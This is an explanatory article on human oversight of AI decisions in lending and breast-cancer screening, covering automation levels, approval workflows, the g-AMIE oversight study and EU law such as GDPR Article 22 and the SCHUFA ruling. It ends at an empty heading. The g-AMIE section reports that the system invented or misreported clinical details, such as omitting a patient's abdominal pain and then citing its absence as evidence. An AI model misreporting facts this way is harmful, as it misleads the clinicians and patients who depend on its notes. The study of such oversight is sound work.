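# Advisory and automatic AI decisions in credit scoring and medical diagnosis

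## What advisory and automatic decisions are

Lenders and hospitals use statistical models to estimate things they cannot observe directly, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan or whether a patient has a disease. In an *advisory system*, a person receives the model's output and makes the decision. An *automatic decision* takes effect without any person acting on the individual case. Banks and hospitals often describe their advisory systems as having a "human in the loop", a phrase that AMIA, the American Medical Informatics Association, calls "widely endorsed but poorly defined". What the person does and at which point matters, so this section first breaks a decision into steps.

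### A loan and a mammogram, step by step

Suppose a woman applies online for 8,000 dollars to replace her car. The lender's model uses her income, debts and payment history to estimate a 7% chance that she will default. To turn this estimate into a decision, the lender also needs a *cut-off*, the score at which the treatment of a case changes. If the lender refuses everyone above 10%, the decision is to approve her application. The lender then puts the decision into effect by issuing the agreement and paying out the money.

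The estimate is a forecast that can be checked against later repayments, while the cut-off is a business choice. If a repaid loan earns the lender 600 dollars and a default costs it 5,400, the expected profit at default probability *p* is 600(1 − *p*) − 5,400*p*, which reaches zero at *p* = 10%. A more cautious lender would set the cut-off below 10%, so two lenders with the same model can treat the same applicant differently. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), which the US deposit insurer wrote for its bank examiners, leaves each bank to choose where scores enter its process and to set cut-offs that suit its appetite for risk.

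A screening mammogram is an X-ray of the breasts of a woman who has no symptoms. The model's estimate is a score for how likely the image is to show cancer, and the cut-off is the score above which the software marks the image as suspicious. The decision is whether to recall the woman for further tests, and it is carried out by sending a letter or making an appointment. Recall comes before any diagnosis, which requires more imaging and perhaps a biopsy.

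People set the cut-off in both cases, usually long before the applicant applies or the patient arrives. An automatic decision still depends on human choices, but managers or doctors made them for everyone at once.

### The errors on each side

A lender can refuse an applicant who would have repaid or lend to one who defaults. A screening programme can miss a cancer or recall a healthy woman for tests she did not need. Moving the cut-off makes one type of error less common and the other more common.

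In an invented but plausible example, 60 of 10,000 women screened have cancer. The model's *sensitivity*, the share of diseased cases it flags, is 90%, and its *specificity*, the share of healthy cases it clears, is 95%. It flags 54 of the cancers and misses 6. It also flags 497 healthy women, so only about one flagged woman in ten has the disease. Lowering the cut-off might raise sensitivity to 95% and reduce specificity to 90%. The programme would then find three more cancers and flag another 497 healthy women, and no model can determine whether that is worth it.

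The low share of true alarms comes more from the rarity of the disease than from any defect in the model. Engineers met the same problem in aviation. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, warns that when an event is rare, even a very sensitive alarm system will produce mostly false alarms, and that operators who hear too many of them come to ignore the alarms or switch them off.

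Some errors are also harder to detect than others. A bad loan shows up in the lender's accounts within months, but a good applicant who is refused borrows elsewhere or not at all, and the lender never learns of its mistake. In screening, follow-up tests usually show that a healthy woman was recalled needlessly, while a missed cancer may stay hidden until symptoms appear or the next screening round. Anyone who wants to know whether human review improves decisions has to find these hidden errors.

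### What a person can add, and how it goes wrong

*Human validation* is a required and recorded act by an authorised person before a model's output takes effect. A radiologist validates the software's draft report by opening the image, comparing the draft with it and signing the report, provided that nothing reaches the patient before it is signed. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, argues for placing human oversight before irreversible or high-consequence actions, when it can still change them, instead of adding it as "a nominal final review".

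*Token approval* is validation without real examination of the case. A loan officer with 300 files in the queue might confirm each recommendation after four seconds. The audit log would list 300 approvals, each with a name and a time, and only the four-second gaps would suggest that the officer hadn't read the files. In 2025 the European Central Bank held workshops with 13 banks, 10 of which used AI for credit scoring. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), which is based on the banks' own accounts, the "human in the loop" in some cases only explained the credit decision to customers who asked. Those decisions were automatic, without even token approval, because the person became involved only after they had taken effect.

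An *override* is a person's decision that departs from the model's recommendation. For example, if the model scores an applicant as too risky, a loan officer might still approve her after she shows that the default on her file belongs to someone else with the same name. Overrides can correct errors or introduce them, and the record of an override alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

*Automation bias* means following a wrong output, or missing something the system failed to flag, because one relies on the system. The FAA standard calls these errors of commission and errors of omission. A radiologist makes an error of commission by recalling a woman because the software marked a shadow, even though her earlier images show that it is old and harmless. A radiologist makes an error of omission by missing a tumour in an area the software left unmarked. Automation bias differs from token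 approval because a conscientious reader who spends several minutes on the image can still search the unmarked areas less thoroughly. Training may not eliminate the bias, as the FAA expected early training to reduce errors of commission among new users but to have less effect on errors of omission and on experts' errors.

The opposite fault is *algorithm aversion*, which means giving a model's output less weight than its accuracy warrants. For example, a loan officer might disregard a model's scores after one borrower it rated safe defaulted within weeks, even though the scores predict default better than the officer does. Frequent disagreement with a model does not prove aversion, because the right weight depends on how accurate the model is. In the screening example above, nine in ten flags are false, so a radiologist who dismisses most of them after a proper look is using the software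 well.

Designers of most advisory systems hope for *complementarity*, which means that the person and the model together do better than either alone. The software might detect a faint cluster of calcium specks that a tired radiologist would miss, while the radiologist might recognise another spot the software marked as the scar of an old biopsy. The standard is demanding because advice can help the person without meeting it. Suppose a radiologist working alone judges 80 cases in 100 correctly, the model 90, and the radiologist with the model's advice 87. The advice has helped the radiologist, but the two together still do worse than the model, so on accuracy alone the hospital would do better to use the model by itself.

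### Levels of automation

People and software can share decisions in many ways, and engineers were classifying these arrangements long before anyone applied the idea to credit or radiology. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles, introduced a scale of ten levels. At the lowest level in the version that the FAA standard reproduces, the system offers no assistance. At higher levels, it offers a full set of options, then a few, then a single suggestion. Above that, it carries out an action once the user approves, and one level higher it gives the user a limited time to veto before it acts. At the remaining levels, it acts and informs the user afterwards, if at all.

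Replacing required approval with a veto changes what happens when nobody responds. If a loan officer must approve a loan, it waits while the officer is away from the desk. If the officer only has the option to veto it, the loan goes out without any person having acted on the case, so the decision is automatic by the definition used here.

Software may do one part of a task alone and leave another entirely to people, which a single ladder of automation levels doesn't show. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four kinds of function that designers can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. The last three correspond roughly to the estimate, the decision and the act in the two examples. A mammogram system can automate the analysis completely while a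 radiologist makes every decision. Parasuraman and colleagues also argued that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it, so a radiologist who reads with software does a somewhat different job from one who reads without it.

Liu and Liu (2026) present the newest scale for medicine in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, a viewpoint article published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research on November 24, 2026. The scale has five levels, A0 to A4. The article covers only clinical software, but the levels also fit lending fairly well. The cases in the table are illustrations.

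| Level | Loan application | Screening mammogram |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Software displays the applicant's debts and payment history | Software displays earlier images beside the new one |
| A1, advisory decision support | Software recommends refusal; an officer decides and enters the decision | Software marks a suspicious area; a radiologist decides on recall |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Software prepares the loan agreement and releases it when an officer confirms | Software prepares the recall letter and sends it when a radiologist signs |
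| A3, bounded delegated action | Software approves and pays out loans below a set amount and risk score | Software issues the all-clear for low-scoring images that no radiologist has read |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Software manages a credit line over years and revises its own plan | Software plans a woman's screening and follow-up and revises the plan as results arrive |

Up to A2, nothing takes effect until a person deals with the individual case. From A3 upward, people authorise a class of actions in advance and the software carries them out. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, also from 2026, places its critical transition at the same point, between advice and delegated execution.

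Liu and Liu require authorisation at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. If a hospital's radiologists sign prepared letters without looking at the images, their authorisation is not informed. The hospital's system is then nominally A2 but in practice close to A3, without the limits and safeguards that the hospital would presumably want before it delegated the task openly.

The levels apply to a task and an action within a particular workflow, not to a piece of software. One mammography product can work at A3 when it clears low-scoring images and at A1 when it marks the others for a radiologist. Lenders combine levels in a similar way through *referral*, sending a case to a person under a fixed rule. A lender might approve automatically below a 5% chance of default, refuse automatically above 15%, and refer everyone in between to an officer, including the applicant with the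 7% estimate. Liu and Liu do not treat the higher levels as a goal, and accept that A1 or A2 may remain appropriate. Their scale is a proposal, and they leave it to independent evaluation to test whether different people would assign the same system to the same level.

### Why lending went one way and diagnosis the other

Most consumer loan applications of the kind described here now sit at or near A3, and most software for reading mammograms at A1. Upstart, an American company whose models serve more than 100 banks and credit unions, says more than 90% of its loans are fully automated, with "no human intervention by Upstart". The figure covers only loans made, not failed applications, and does not rule out intervention by the partner banks' staff. European banks appear more cautious. Those in the ECB's workshops used AI credit scores to support human decisions except for small retail loans,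 which the ECB's slides describe in one place as "sometimes" automated and in another as "often". *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reported that the banks aimed for more human validation where the risk was higher, and warned against generalising from the small sample.

The economics of small loans explain much of this. An instalment portfolio usually consists of many small loans, according to *Installment Loans* (1998), a handbook from the OCC, the US regulator of national banks. An hour of an officer's time uses up a significant part of the 600 dollars that the car loan earns. Scoring is also fast and applies the same criteria to everybody, two advantages that the OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) lists. And a lender can absorb individual mistakes as long as the portfolio as a whole makes money.

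A hospital cannot offset one patient's missed cancer with another's correct all-clear in that way. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, a 2026 framework for dividing tasks between doctors and software, places high-stakes diagnostic judgement among the tasks that doctors should not delegate, along with those whose results are hard to verify or whose harm may be irreversible. When the Shared CAIRE project asked clinicians and patient participants about disagreements between a doctor and an AI tool, both groups assumed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. This belief about the law may be inaccurate, but it also gives doctors who hold it good reason to insist on making the final decision.

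Screening mammography fits this division less well than most of medicine does. The images are standardised, numerous and nearly all normal, so the work looks rather like consumer credit. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025), which covers healthcare in general, proposes letting software act alone on some cases and support clinicians on the rest, an arrangement that would suit screening mammography.

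## How software is built to wait for a person's approval

A loan application or a scan waits for a person only if the software cannot finish the decision without one. The workflow's designer chooses in advance which outputs take effect at once, which go to somebody's screen, and what that person must do there. Large lenders use fairly similar arrangements. Hospitals can choose from several quite different ones, some of which leave more to the software than the phrase "a radiologist reads every image" implies.

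### From the application to the loan book

The woman who wants 8,000 dollars to replace her car fills in an online form, and the lender's software requests her record from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment histories from many lenders. The software then selects a model, because scoring systems rarely have just one. An example in the OCC's *Credit Card Lending*, a 2021 handbook for bank examiners, has seven: one for applicants with little or no credit history, three for people who have fallen behind on payments, and three for people with longer, cleaner records. Some banks also combine two scores. In the OCC's illustration, a bank selects 1,500 of 2,500 borrowers using only its own score, and 5.7% of those selected fall behind. Adding the bureau's score reduces this to 5.1% for the same number of loans.

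Next, the software compares the result with two cut-offs, 5% and 15% in the earlier example, and refers the cases between them to a person. The OCC calls this a "gray zone" strategy and reports that most large retail lenders use it, while small banks with few applications tend to treat the score as one of the things an officer considers.

A referred case can arrive with the software's recommendation attached. The OCC's *Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management* (2026) lists four possible results of an automated process: automatic approval, automatic refusal, recommended approval and recommended refusal. Generally, only cases with a recommendation go to staff. Most unsecured loans are approved or refused automatically, and managers prefer to handle as many applications as they can this way because it is cheaper.

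The woman's application appears on an officer's screen with her 7% estimate. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a prototype of such a screen. It shows the estimated probability of default, a risk band, the facts that raised or lowered the estimate, relevant passages from the lending policy, and statistics from the loan portfolio. The list of facts serves much the same purpose as *reason codes*, the short standard statements that lenders attach to scores, such as "debts high relative to income". Tiwari keeps the model's output, the policy text and the statistics separate so that the officer can tell where each piece of evidence came from.

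Small design choices on this screen can change how risky an applicant looks. For one applicant, the model's raw estimate was a 90% chance of default. After calibration, which adjusts estimates to match the default rates in past data, it was 61%. CredWise also labels anyone between 15% and 30% "medium risk" but predicts default from 23% upward, so an applicant at 25% is labeled medium risk and also predicted to default. Officers would have many predictions to correct. Among 56,311 loans from 2018, the model predicted 22,091 defaults, but only 5,749 of those borrowers defaulted. Tiwari checked the complete package of evidence for only one applicant, which shows what such a screen can hold but not how well officers would use it.

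If the officer goes against the score, the software records an override. The OCC calls it a low-side override when an officer approves an applicant who scored below the cut-off, and a high-side override when an officer refuses one who scored above it. Banks typically log the reason, the sales channel, the officer and the score band, then track how the loans perform. According to the OCC, low-side overrides often perform worse than loans above the cut-off, while high-side overrides can't be tracked because no loan was made. Banks generally limit both types. A high count can mean that the model lacks important information, that officers are undermining a good model, or that they are discriminating illegally.

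Larger or riskier loans may need a second approval. A bank can set a lending limit for each officer and send anything above it to a senior colleague or a committee. The OCC notes that an independent credit officer can be more objective, and that committees share knowledge but respond slowly and make it less clear who is accountable. It recommends no single arrangement. Whoever approves the loan usually cannot pay it out, because banks give that job to staff outside the lending department.

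### Where the software enters a diagnosis

In the simplest arrangement, the software marks the mammogram automatically before the radiologist opens it, and the radiologist sees these marks while deciding whether to recall the patient. Designers can instead hide the marks until the radiologist has entered an opinion, then show them and allow a revision. The software must save the first opinion before showing the marks. Reading this way takes longer, and later experiments test whether the order changes clinicians' conclusions.

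Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram separately, with a third opinion or a discussion when they disagree. Software can also replace one of the two. The other radiologist then reads as before, and another person settles disagreements between the radiologist and the software. A person still decides whether to recall each patient, but the software helps determine which images get a further look. If both the software and the radiologist miss a cancer, nobody else checks the image.

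A triage tool automatically reorders the queue of scans. The radiologist must still read every scan and make the diagnosis, but no person decides who waits. Suppose a radiologist needs six minutes for each head scan, and the tool moves five flagged scans ahead of one from a patient whose bleed it has missed. That patient waits another half hour, though the radiologist may well still find the bleed.

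Some software checks a clinician's decisions in the background. It compares what the clinician enters with its own estimate and interrupts only when it detects a possible error, for example when a doctor starts to discharge a patient whose blood test suggests a heart attack. The doctor must then change the decision or confirm it. In all other cases the software decides by itself that no warning is necessary. This demands much less of the doctor's attention, but it can also encourage automation bias, because a doctor who expects to be warned of errors may take the absence of a warning as a sign that all is well.

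Finally, the software can draft the whole report and hold it until a radiologist signs. The radiologist has to compare the draft with the image, correct it and take responsibility for it. This shifts the work from writing to checking. A finding the draft omits is harder to notice than it may seem, because there is no wrong sentence to correct.

### What makes the software wait

A policy that officers must approve every loan does little if the scoring software can itself write to the loan book. The most reliable safeguard is to withhold that permission. The scoring service's account can read applications and store recommendations in its own table. The payment system releases money only when it finds an approval entered under an officer's login. In a hospital, the diagnostic tool can fill in an order for a biopsy, but the ordering system accepts the order only from a clinician's account.

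Tiwari applies part of this idea in CredWise. Its database component can only read approved tables, and the software blocks commands that would destroy data and requests that chain several commands together. A program that scored an applicant, recorded the approval and paid out the loan would also remove banks' separation between approving loans and paying them out.

Designers can also interrupt the user. A *hard stop* blocks the next step until the person does something, such as opening the image or entering a reason. A *soft stop* displays a warning that the person can dismiss. Some warnings are weaker still. Fannie Mae, which buys mortgages from American lenders, provides them with underwriting software that displays "red flag" messages, for instance when a lender has resubmitted a loan unusually often, which may point to manipulated data. According to its *Selling Guide*, the messages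 do not affect the software's recommendation, and their absence does not mean that Fannie Mae accepts the data. Making such a message a hard stop would catch more manipulation but would also delay lenders who were correcting honest mistakes.

Defaults are less visible than stops but may matter as much. Suppose the officer's screen opens with the recommended answer already selected and asks for a written reason only if the officer changes it. Disagreeing then takes more work than agreeing, which gives a busy officer a reason to agree that is unrelated to the applicant. Asking for a reason in both cases would remove the imbalance, although officers might soon paste in the same sentence every time. A lender that wants to keep overrides rare may prefer to require a reason only for changes.

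A time-out determines what happens when nobody responds. The case can stay in the queue, move to another reviewer, or be approved or refused by default, in which case the decision is automatic. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes two medical chat services that handle this differently. At K Health, a chatbot conducts the first interview and suggests diagnoses and treatments, but the company issues no prescription without a physician's explicit review. At Alan, a doctor must rate every reply from the chat agent Mo within 15 minutes, and can edit replies or take over the conversation. If the patient reads a reply before the doctor rates it, the doctor is monitoring Mo's replies rather than approving them in advance.

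In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) warn that required review can delay emergency care. They propose active human involvement where the risk is medium or high and supervision from a distance where it is low. This rule doesn't fully solve the problem, because emergencies are both high-risk and urgent. A hospital might reasonably let software summon a stroke team without approval but require a doctor to order the treatment.

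Audit logs are used to check approvals after they are made. The OCC expects a clear trail showing how each approval was made. A log useful for judging human validation would need to include the model version, what the screen displayed, when the reviewer opened and closed the file, and what the reviewer changed. Even then, it can help enforce review only if a manager reads it and acts on it. None of these mechanisms can make a person think about the case, so token approval remains possible.

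In April 2026, American bank supervisors replaced their guidance on the risks of bank models and withdrew several older documents, including the OCC's 1997 bulletin on credit scoring (Orrick, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks*, 2026). The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the supervisors call "novel and rapidly evolving" (quoted in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*). For a bank with a system like CredWise, the guidance would presumably apply to the default estimate but not to the language-model agents that collect evidence for the officer.

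### Choosing which decisions to validate

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications in a month. The software passes 620, refers 150 and fails 230. A proper review takes 30 minutes, enough time for an officer to read the file, check a document or two and perhaps phone the applicant. The table compares this with a two-minute review.

| Cases a person validates | Number | Hours at 30 minutes each | Hours at 2 minutes each |
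|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals only | 150 | 75 | 5 |
| Refusals only | 230 | 115 | 7.7 |
| Referrals and refusals | 380 | 190 | 12.7 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 500 | 33.3 |

When officers review only referrals, they spend their time on applicants near the cut-offs. The software decides the other 850 applications automatically. If a credit bureau has mixed up two people with the same name, the victim is probably among the 230 failures, and no officer will see the file.

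Reviewing only refusals would protect that applicant, but the lender would need another rule for the 150 cases in the middle, and no person would check for bad loans. Reviewing both the refusals and the middle cases takes 190 hours and leaves only the approvals automatic.

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), part of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), insures mortgage lenders against default and provides a scorecard that cannot reject a loan. According to HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard*, the result is either "Accept", which normally means that the FHA will insure the loan without a manual underwriting review, or "Refer", which means that an underwriter must assess it. Under an older FHA guide, the paperwork for accepted loans carries the scorecard's identification number in place of an underwriter's. A person must still assess the property's appraisal, and HUD holds the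 lender solely responsible for the underwriting decision.

However, "refer" does not always mean that the applicant gets a second chance. According to Fannie Mae's *B3-2-07, Refer with Caution Recommendations* (2023), the company's software marks a loan "Refer with Caution" when the company does not accept that level of risk in loans underwritten through the software.

Having officers validate every decision adds 310 hours of work a month for the 620 approvals. If an officer's hour costs 60 dollars, that is 18,600 dollars a month. A default costs this lender 5,400 dollars, so to cover their cost, the officers would have to prevent at least four defaults among the 620 without turning away any good borrowers.

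At two minutes each, officers could validate all 1,000 applications in about 33 hours, less than half the time that another lender spends on 150 careful reviews. The first lender could truthfully advertise that a person approves every decision. But in two minutes an officer can only check the name and the amount, glance at the reason codes and click. Reading three months of bank statements or asking the applicant about a gap in employment takes longer, and that is where an officer might learn something missing from the model's data. A lender with only 75 officer hours a month has to choose between giving 150 files half an hour each and giving all 1,000 files four and a half minutes each.

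### Google's guardrailed AMIE

Google researchers tested the draft-and-sign arrangement on medical conversations and measured what the physician's review added. AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research system that interviews patients by text and works out possible diagnoses. Vedadi and colleagues built a restricted version, g-AMIE, that is not allowed to give individual medical advice, which they define as a diagnosis or recommendation fitted to the patient's situation.

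The system, built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model, has three parts. The first interviews the patient, taking a history and asking questions that help distinguish between the most likely diagnoses, then summarises what it has learned so that the patient can correct it. The second screens each reply for individual advice before the patient sees it and rewrites the reply if necessary, with up to three attempts. When the interview ends, the third writes a medical note and a draft message to the patient.

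A physician then opens the case in the "clinician cockpit", an interface the researchers designed with the help of ten outpatient doctors. It shows the full transcript, the note and the message. The physician can edit the note and the message, and must either approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The interview is already over, so the physician can review the case at any convenient time.

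For the experiment, actors played patients in 60 scripted scenarios. They went through each scenario once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician early in independent practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians had to follow the same rule against individual advice as g-AMIE and write the same documents. More experienced physicians reviewed all the cases without knowing who had conducted the interview, and a separate group of physicians rated the results. An AI rater compared the leading diagnoses with the scripted answers.

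| Share of scenarios | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview contained no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis was correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Raters favoured the overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

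The first row depends on a single rater's view of what counts as advice. When three raters labelled earlier conversations for advice, they agreed only 80% of the time. Raters found no g-AMIE interview that definitely contained advice.

The physicians' edits improved the diagnosis in 4 of g-AMIE's 60 cases and made it worse in 13. But a qualitative analysis found that the physicians consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had invented or misreported, some of which could have mattered. In one case, g-AMIE left the patient's upper right abdominal pain out of its note and used the absence of pain there as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder. The edits also tended to improve follow-up plans but worsen the choice of tests.

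So the review worked as a check on facts but did not reliably improve the diagnosis. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that regression towards the mean may explain part of the pattern, since a better draft leaves more room for an edit to make it worse. The reviewers also had no training for the task, and they may have edited with billing or record-keeping in mind while the raters judged clinical quality. Gemini 2.0 Flash is no longer a leading model, and if a newer model wrote better drafts, physicians would have fewer errors to correct but just as many chances to introduce new ones.

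Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a complete text consultation had taken in an earlier study. Because the two times come from separate experiments, the difference may not hold up. The reviewers found the work mentally demanding, partly because g-AMIE wrote much longer notes than the clinicians did.

The comparison with clinicians deserves less weight than the results for edits. Physicians normally give advice during a consultation, but those in the study had to withhold it, in a workflow built around the strengths of AI. Stutz and Harris (2025) acknowledge in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* that the study probably underestimates clinicians' abilities significantly. All the researchers worked for Alphabet, Google's parent company, which funded the study. The study also used actors with scripted illnesses, who are a limited substitute for patients.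 A nationwide randomised study with the company Included Health is still under way, according to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*.

The cockpit may have limited what the reviewers could contribute. In interviews, they complained that it gave them too little freedom to contact the patient directly or arrange more urgent care. A physician who doubted the note could reread the transcript but could not ask the patient another question before deciding whether to send the message.

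## What the law requires of credit decisions, and its reasons

European Union law limits which of these arrangements a lender can use. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts automatic decisions about people, and newer laws on AI and consumer credit add further duties. American lenders may refuse credit automatically but must tell applicants why.

The European rule goes back to 1978, when France prohibited administrative and private decisions that judged a person's conduct solely from an automated profile. An EU directive of 1995 adopted a similar rule. In 1992, the European Commission warned in its explanation of the draft directive that a computer's output looks objective and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. Researchers now call this automation bias, but the drafters still relied on a human decision-maker as the remedy.

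### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them "similarly significantly". The preamble, which guides the regulation's interpretation, cites the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An automatic approval probably falls under the article too, because it creates a contract, though few borrowers would object to one.

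In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition in principle, although it is worded as a right. A lender that ignores it breaks the law even if no applicant complains.

A lender may still decide automatically when the decision is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. If the lender relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state her view and contest the decision. The Court held that a national law authorising automatic decisions must provide the same rights. Article 22 also restricts automatic decisions based on health data and other sensitive information, which could affect a lender whose model uses bank statements showing payments to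 a clinic.

Lenders and regulators can disagree about when an automatic decision is "necessary" for a contract. Reviewing all 1,000 applications in the earlier example would take 500 officer hours a month, or about three full-time officers. The lender could hire them, so automation isn't strictly necessary, but human review would make each loan more expensive and slower to arrange. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities read "necessary" narrowly and asked whether a less intrusive method would work. They accepted that a very large number of cases can make routine human involvement impractical, but didn't specify how many.

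Under the same guidelines, human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the software's result without influencing it does not count. A lender's decisions would therefore still fall under Article 22 if its officer confirmed 300 recommendations four seconds apart. The same is true if the officer reads every file but has no authority to depart from the score, or has that authority but sees only a name and a number.

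It is harder to classify an officer who has the power to overrule the model, the applicant's file and half an hour to review it, but who still agrees with the model 97% of the time. The officer may be giving token approval, or may be carefully reviewing the decisions of a good model. A regulator could not tell which from the agreement rate alone and would need the detailed logs described earlier.

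The GDPR therefore leaves a lender two lawful ways to handle the application for the 8,000-dollar car loan. An officer can genuinely decide it, in which case Article 22 does not apply. Or the software can decide it under one of the exceptions, and an officer examines it only if the applicant asks. Only the first is an advisory system, but the second takes much less officer time. If one in ten of the 230 refused applicants asks for a half-hour review, officers spend 11.5 hours a month on reviews, compared with 115 hours to check every refusal.

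### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies lenders and other businesses with scores estimating how likely a person is to meet payment commitments. A woman identified as OQ in the judgment was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but it treated the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

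OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court noticed a gap in her protection, because the lender that had made the decision could not explain SCHUFA's score, while SCHUFA, which could explain it, claimed to have made no decision. The court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

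On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a credit bureau makes a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when it calculates a person's score, if a lender draws strongly on that score and it plays a determining role in whether the person gets credit. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation. The decision was solely automated because software alone produced the score. Its effect on the applicant was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, an insufficient score led a bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

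The SCHUFA judgment applied the legal test at an earlier step, when the credit bureau produces the score. Under the guidelines, a bank could avoid Article 22 by having a competent officer decide. After the judgment, an officer at the bank does not necessarily protect the bureau, because the judges looked at how far the score determined the result, not at whether a person entered it. They feared that lenders and bureaus could otherwise avoid the rule by dividing the work between two companies.

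The judgment does not quantify "strongly". If one bank refuses everyone below a certain SCHUFA score, and another has an officer weigh the score alongside other facts, the same score would be a decision when sent to the first bank but probably not when sent to the second. A bureau can therefore comply only if it knows how its clients use its scores. A high rate of refusals after low scores shows that a score is influential, but not whether officers examined the applicants' files, because good officers would also refuse most of these applicants if low scores correctly identify people who will default.

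Credit scoring remained legal after the judgment, but SCHUFA now needed an exception. The Wiesbaden judges doubted that the existing German provision was enough, since it regulated the use of scores and not their calculation, and the Court of Justice left that question to them. In February 2024 the German government approved a bill that would have created a new legal basis for scoring and barred bureaus from calculating scores from addresses, names, social network data or bank account transactions. The bill lapsed because parliament had not passed it by the early election of 2025. SCHUFA reported that most of its clients considered the score important but not the only factor in whether they signed a contract. That is hard to reconcile with the finding about refusals "in almost all cases", although the finding concerned bank loans, and SCHUFA also serves shops and telephone companies.

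### The right to an explanation

Refused applicants need to understand a credit score to contest it. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on how much a company must tell them, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit as insufficient. She asked for the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that people subject to automated decisions are entitled to under the GDPR.

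The judges held that the company must explain, in a form she can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not satisfy this duty. They suggested that telling her how far the result would have changed if her data had been different could be enough. For the car loan, the explanation might be that the model would have estimated a 12% chance of default instead of 16% if the applicant had owed 3,000 dollars less on her credit cards. The applicant could then check the debt figure or pay off some of the debt.

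The judges ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. Companies can still protect valuable details of a model, but they no longer decide alone what counts as a trade secret.

An explanation of this kind can accurately describe how the model treats the applicant even if the model is poor. It also helps only applicants who ask for it. Someone who assumes that the refusal was justified will not request an explanation or discover that another person's default is on her file.

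### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The proposal reworded the individual's right not to be subject to automated decisions as a rule allowing companies to make them if one of the three existing conditions was met. An automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, so a lender would no longer have to justify not hiring more loan officers.

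Governments negotiate such proposals in the Council of the EU, whose first compromise text, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), is dated 20 February. According to the *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, the text appeared to remove the change to Article 22, which EDRi welcomed. By April, however, the Council's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), contained a new version of the change. It kept the structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions, as several governments had demanded, but a recital (a paragraph of the preamble) adopted the Commission's looser reading of "necessary". The Council's draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept that reading and added that a company with several equally effective automated methods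 should use the least intrusive one.

The governments were due to approve a position at the end of June. A group led by Germany asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a notice from the Czech association AAVIT. The governments reached agreement on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Neither Rudl nor White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, mentions Article 22 among the points agreed. Both concentrate on cookies, the definition of personal data and AI training.

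The European Parliament has not yet settled its position, and Rudl expects it to do so in February 2027. Two of its committees published a joint draft in June 2026 that largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Negotiations between the institutions can begin only after Parliament has agreed on its position, and the existing Article 22 applies until they finish.

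If the April reading became law, it would mainly change when human review happens. Lenders could automate more first decisions with less legal risk, and applicants would keep the right to request human review afterwards. Whether that is a loss depends largely on how many wrongly refused applicants request it.

### The AI Act and the consumer credit directive

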